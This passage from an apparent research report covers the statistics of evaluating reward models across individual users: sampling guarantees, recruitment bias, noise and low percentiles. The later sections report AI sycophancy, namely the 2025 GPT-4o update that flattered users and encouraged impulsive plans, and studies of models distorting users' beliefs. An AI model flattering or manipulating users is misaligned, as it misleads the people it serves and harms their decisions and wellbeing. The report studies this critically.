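Here m is the number of people and n is the number of comparisons from each. W is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, B is how much people's average losses differ, and g depends only on the confidence level. Collecting more comparisons from the same people shrinks W/n but does not change B. Even with unlimited comparisons from 60 people, a tester would still be uncertain about everyone else.

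The standard error of an average accuracy follows the same pattern. Suppose a reward model's average accuracy is 64%, its true accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the tester can collect 10,000 comparisons.

| People | Comparisons from each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 points |

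Asking as many people as possible for one comparison each gives the best estimate of the average. But a single comparison tells us almost nothing about how well the model serves that person, so a robustness test has to give up some precision on the average to learn about individuals.

### What a random sample can guarantee

Suppose a tester draws n users at random, measures each one perfectly, and finds that none is badly served. If a share b of the population is badly served, the probability of this result is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for b gives

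b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 530 people, the number who returned for *PRISM-X*, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about 0.6% of the population is badly served. With 100 people the limit is about 3%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. These limits don't depend on the size of the population.

This is a strong result for a modest sample, but 0.6% of 100 million users is 600,000 people. The guarantee is also much weaker for small groups. If a religious minority makes up 1% of users, a sample of 530 will include about five of its members. Even if all five are well served, we can conclude with the same confidence only that at most 45% of the minority is badly served.

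The calculation still works if a few people are badly served. With five such people among the 530, the observed share is 0.9% and the upper limit is about 2%.

### When recruits differ from everyone else

The formula assumes that every user was equally likely to take part. Recruits for paid online studies have signed up to a platform, can read the instructions and have time to spare. For PRISM-X, they also had to accept a second invitation after almost two years, and about two-thirds of the original participants did not.

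If badly served people are less likely to take part, a sample will underestimate the upper limit on their share of the population. If they are a quarter as likely to take part as everyone else, finding none among 530 recruits puts that limit at 2.2% instead of 0.6%. If they never take part, the sample sets no limit. PRISM's participants all wrote in English, so recruiting more of them would reveal nothing about people who can't.

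Testers often correct for uneven recruitment by giving more weight to under-represented groups, such as older people. This works if the older people who took part resemble those who didn't, but an 80-year-old who rates chatbots on a recruitment platform may not share the preferences of other 80-year-olds. Testers can't check for this difference from the sample alone, but they can recruit through a second channel, such as a community centre, and see whether the results differ.

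### When each person's result is noisy

The formula also assumes that the tester can tell who is badly served, but she has only a few judgements from each person. As noted earlier, PRISM's roughly 20 comparisons per person leave a standard error of about 11 points. *EXACT* (2026) reports that some participants supplied only about ten. For them, the standard error is about 16 points.

Suppose a model's true win rate is 60% for each of the 530 people in a test, with 20 comparisons per person. The lowest observed rate would typically be about 25%, and about 11 people would have observed rates below 40%. A tester who counted those 11 people as badly served would be wrong, because their true rate is also 60%.

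Noise also hides people who are badly served. Someone with a true win rate of 35% has a 40% chance of scoring 40% or more in the test. If the test misses 40% of badly served people, finding none among 530 puts the upper limit on their share at 0.9% instead of 0.6%. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 270 comparisons per person, more than most volunteers would tolerate.

### Hierarchical estimates and low percentiles

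A hierarchical model reduces this problem by applying the partial pooling described earlier to individuals. It assumes that their true win rates follow a common distribution. If true rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 9 points, and each observed rate has a standard error of 11 points, then a person with an observed rate of 25% gets an estimate of 46%. The 95% interval runs from about 32% to 60%, so the language model may serve her badly or about as well as it serves the average person.

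The same approach works for preference weightings. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each user by a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate. The range is wide for a person who has supplied one judgement and narrows as she supplies more.

A low percentile is a better measure than the minimum of how badly the model serves its least satisfied users, because the minimum falls as the sample grows, even without measurement error. If true win rates follow a normal distribution with the average and spread above, the lowest would be about 33% among 530 people and 27% among 5,000. The fifth percentile, the rate that 95% of people exceed, would be 45% in both cases.

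But the result depends on how the tester calculates it:

| Calculation | Fifth percentile |
|---|---|
| From the observed win rates | 37% |
| From the individual hierarchical estimates | 51% |
| From the estimated distribution of true rates | 45% |

Noise makes the observed rates too spread out, and the individual estimates are too close together because each one has moved towards the average. Only the estimated distribution gives the right percentile, so a tester should use it for that and keep the individual estimates for deciding whom to retest.

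Even the fifth percentile can barely reflect a small minority for whom the model does badly. If the model's true win rate were only 20% for 1% of users, the estimated fifth percentile would fall by less than 2 points. The assumed shape of the distribution matters most at its extremes, where there are the fewest people to check it against. As with groups, the most direct check is to retest the people with the lowest estimates.

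### Are preferences shared enough for small samples?

On an optimistic view, people's preferences are mostly combinations of a few common patterns. If so, a tester needs only enough people to reveal the patterns, far fewer than it would take to reveal every combination. A pattern that matters to 2% of users would appear about 11 times in a random sample of 530.

The PRISM results give this some support. With about four comparisons from a new user, Bose and colleagues' method beat the shared reward model by ten points, whereas Barreto and colleagues' artificial users got no benefit from five. This may be because each artificial user's preferences were independent of one another, while real people's preferences tend to be correlated, so a few choices reveal more about a person. The methods also started from different reward models, which could explain part of the difference. In *Uncertainty-Aware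 Variational Reward Factorization*, known and new PRISM users were spread over the learned patterns in similar proportions. In *PRISM-X*, a single model trained on everyone did nearly as well as one tuned to each person.

Real users can also be less varied than one might expect. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* measured how much users differ in the facts and preferences that a language model extracted from their conversations. Randomly chosen users of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were about as varied as the invented users in three synthetic datasets, partly because many of them talked only about coding. But when the researchers filtered the data and selected 5,000 users for variety, this group was more varied than any of the synthetic datasets. WildChat did include unusual users, but a small random sample would have contained few of them.

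The optimistic argument is therefore convincing for averages and for common patterns. It is weaker for rare ones, since a random sample of 530 users has a 59% chance of missing a pattern that matters to one user in a thousand. We can't tell from the PRISM evidence how common such patterns are, because the known and new users in these tests were all recruited through the same process.

### What a rating leaves out

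Even a perfect sample of people would miss anything they can't judge at the time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that preference training assumes people's judgements are stable and can be made immediately. But the value of advice depends on what happens afterwards. In *RLHS* (2025), participants rated help from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model immediately and again after learning the outcome. A version trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher in the first rating, while a version trained with simulated knowledge of outcomes scored higher in the second.

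OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a small trial before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The people in the trial were real users, so a larger group giving the same kind of feedback might well have liked the update too.

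#### Evidence from weeks of use

The best evidence on longer use comes from randomized trials. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that varied in how much they behaved like a friend. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, the friendlier versions scored 11 points higher on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were. By the twentieth session, the lead had fallen to 4 points.

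Over the same period, participants reported growing sadness at the end of their conversations, and the increase was steeper with the friendlier versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. A one-session test would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the friendlier versions and missed the attachment. This matters for PRISM-X, where the preferred models also behaved more like friends. Helpfulness ratings were stable over the month, however, so a single session may be enough to measure helpfulness.

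*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch for flattery. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic model became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the model they most wanted to keep talking to. Because the two experiments had different participants, they don't show that the people who preferred the sycophantic model were the ones it would have made less satisfied.

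People don't always prefer a more flattering chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found a chatbot made deliberately more sycophantic slightly less useful than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. The ordinary chatbot may already have been about as agreeable as they wanted. Kirk and colleagues also found that moderately friendly versions were more popular than very friendly ones.

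Ratings from everyday use show when people notice a problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had chosen to rate. The share of positive ratings was above average when the model might have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions, and also when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted on the model's words or judgements in ways they often regretted. Nobody rated an alternative answer, so the positive ratings don't prove that users preferred the distortion. A standard reward model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged potentially distorting answers.

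#### Why longer tests are harder to interpret

Long tests can give biased results because some people are more likely to drop out than others. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used a chatbot more intensively at the first survey were more likely to be using it at the second, with an odds ratio of 1.97. A developer who surveys only current users will therefore hear too little from those who were dissatisfied and left.

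These trials also estimate only average effects, because each participant uses just one model throughout. If one person's social satisfaction falls, nobody knows whether it would have fallen with the other model too, so a tester can't calculate a fifth percentile of individual harm. Giving everyone both models in turn would help, but the first may change what people want from the second. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had just shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time.

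A tester can still compare average effects between groups, but this requires a large sample. A tester needs about 400 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction. To have the same chance of detecting that effect within a group that makes up 5% of users, a tester who recruits from the general population would need about 8,000 people per model.
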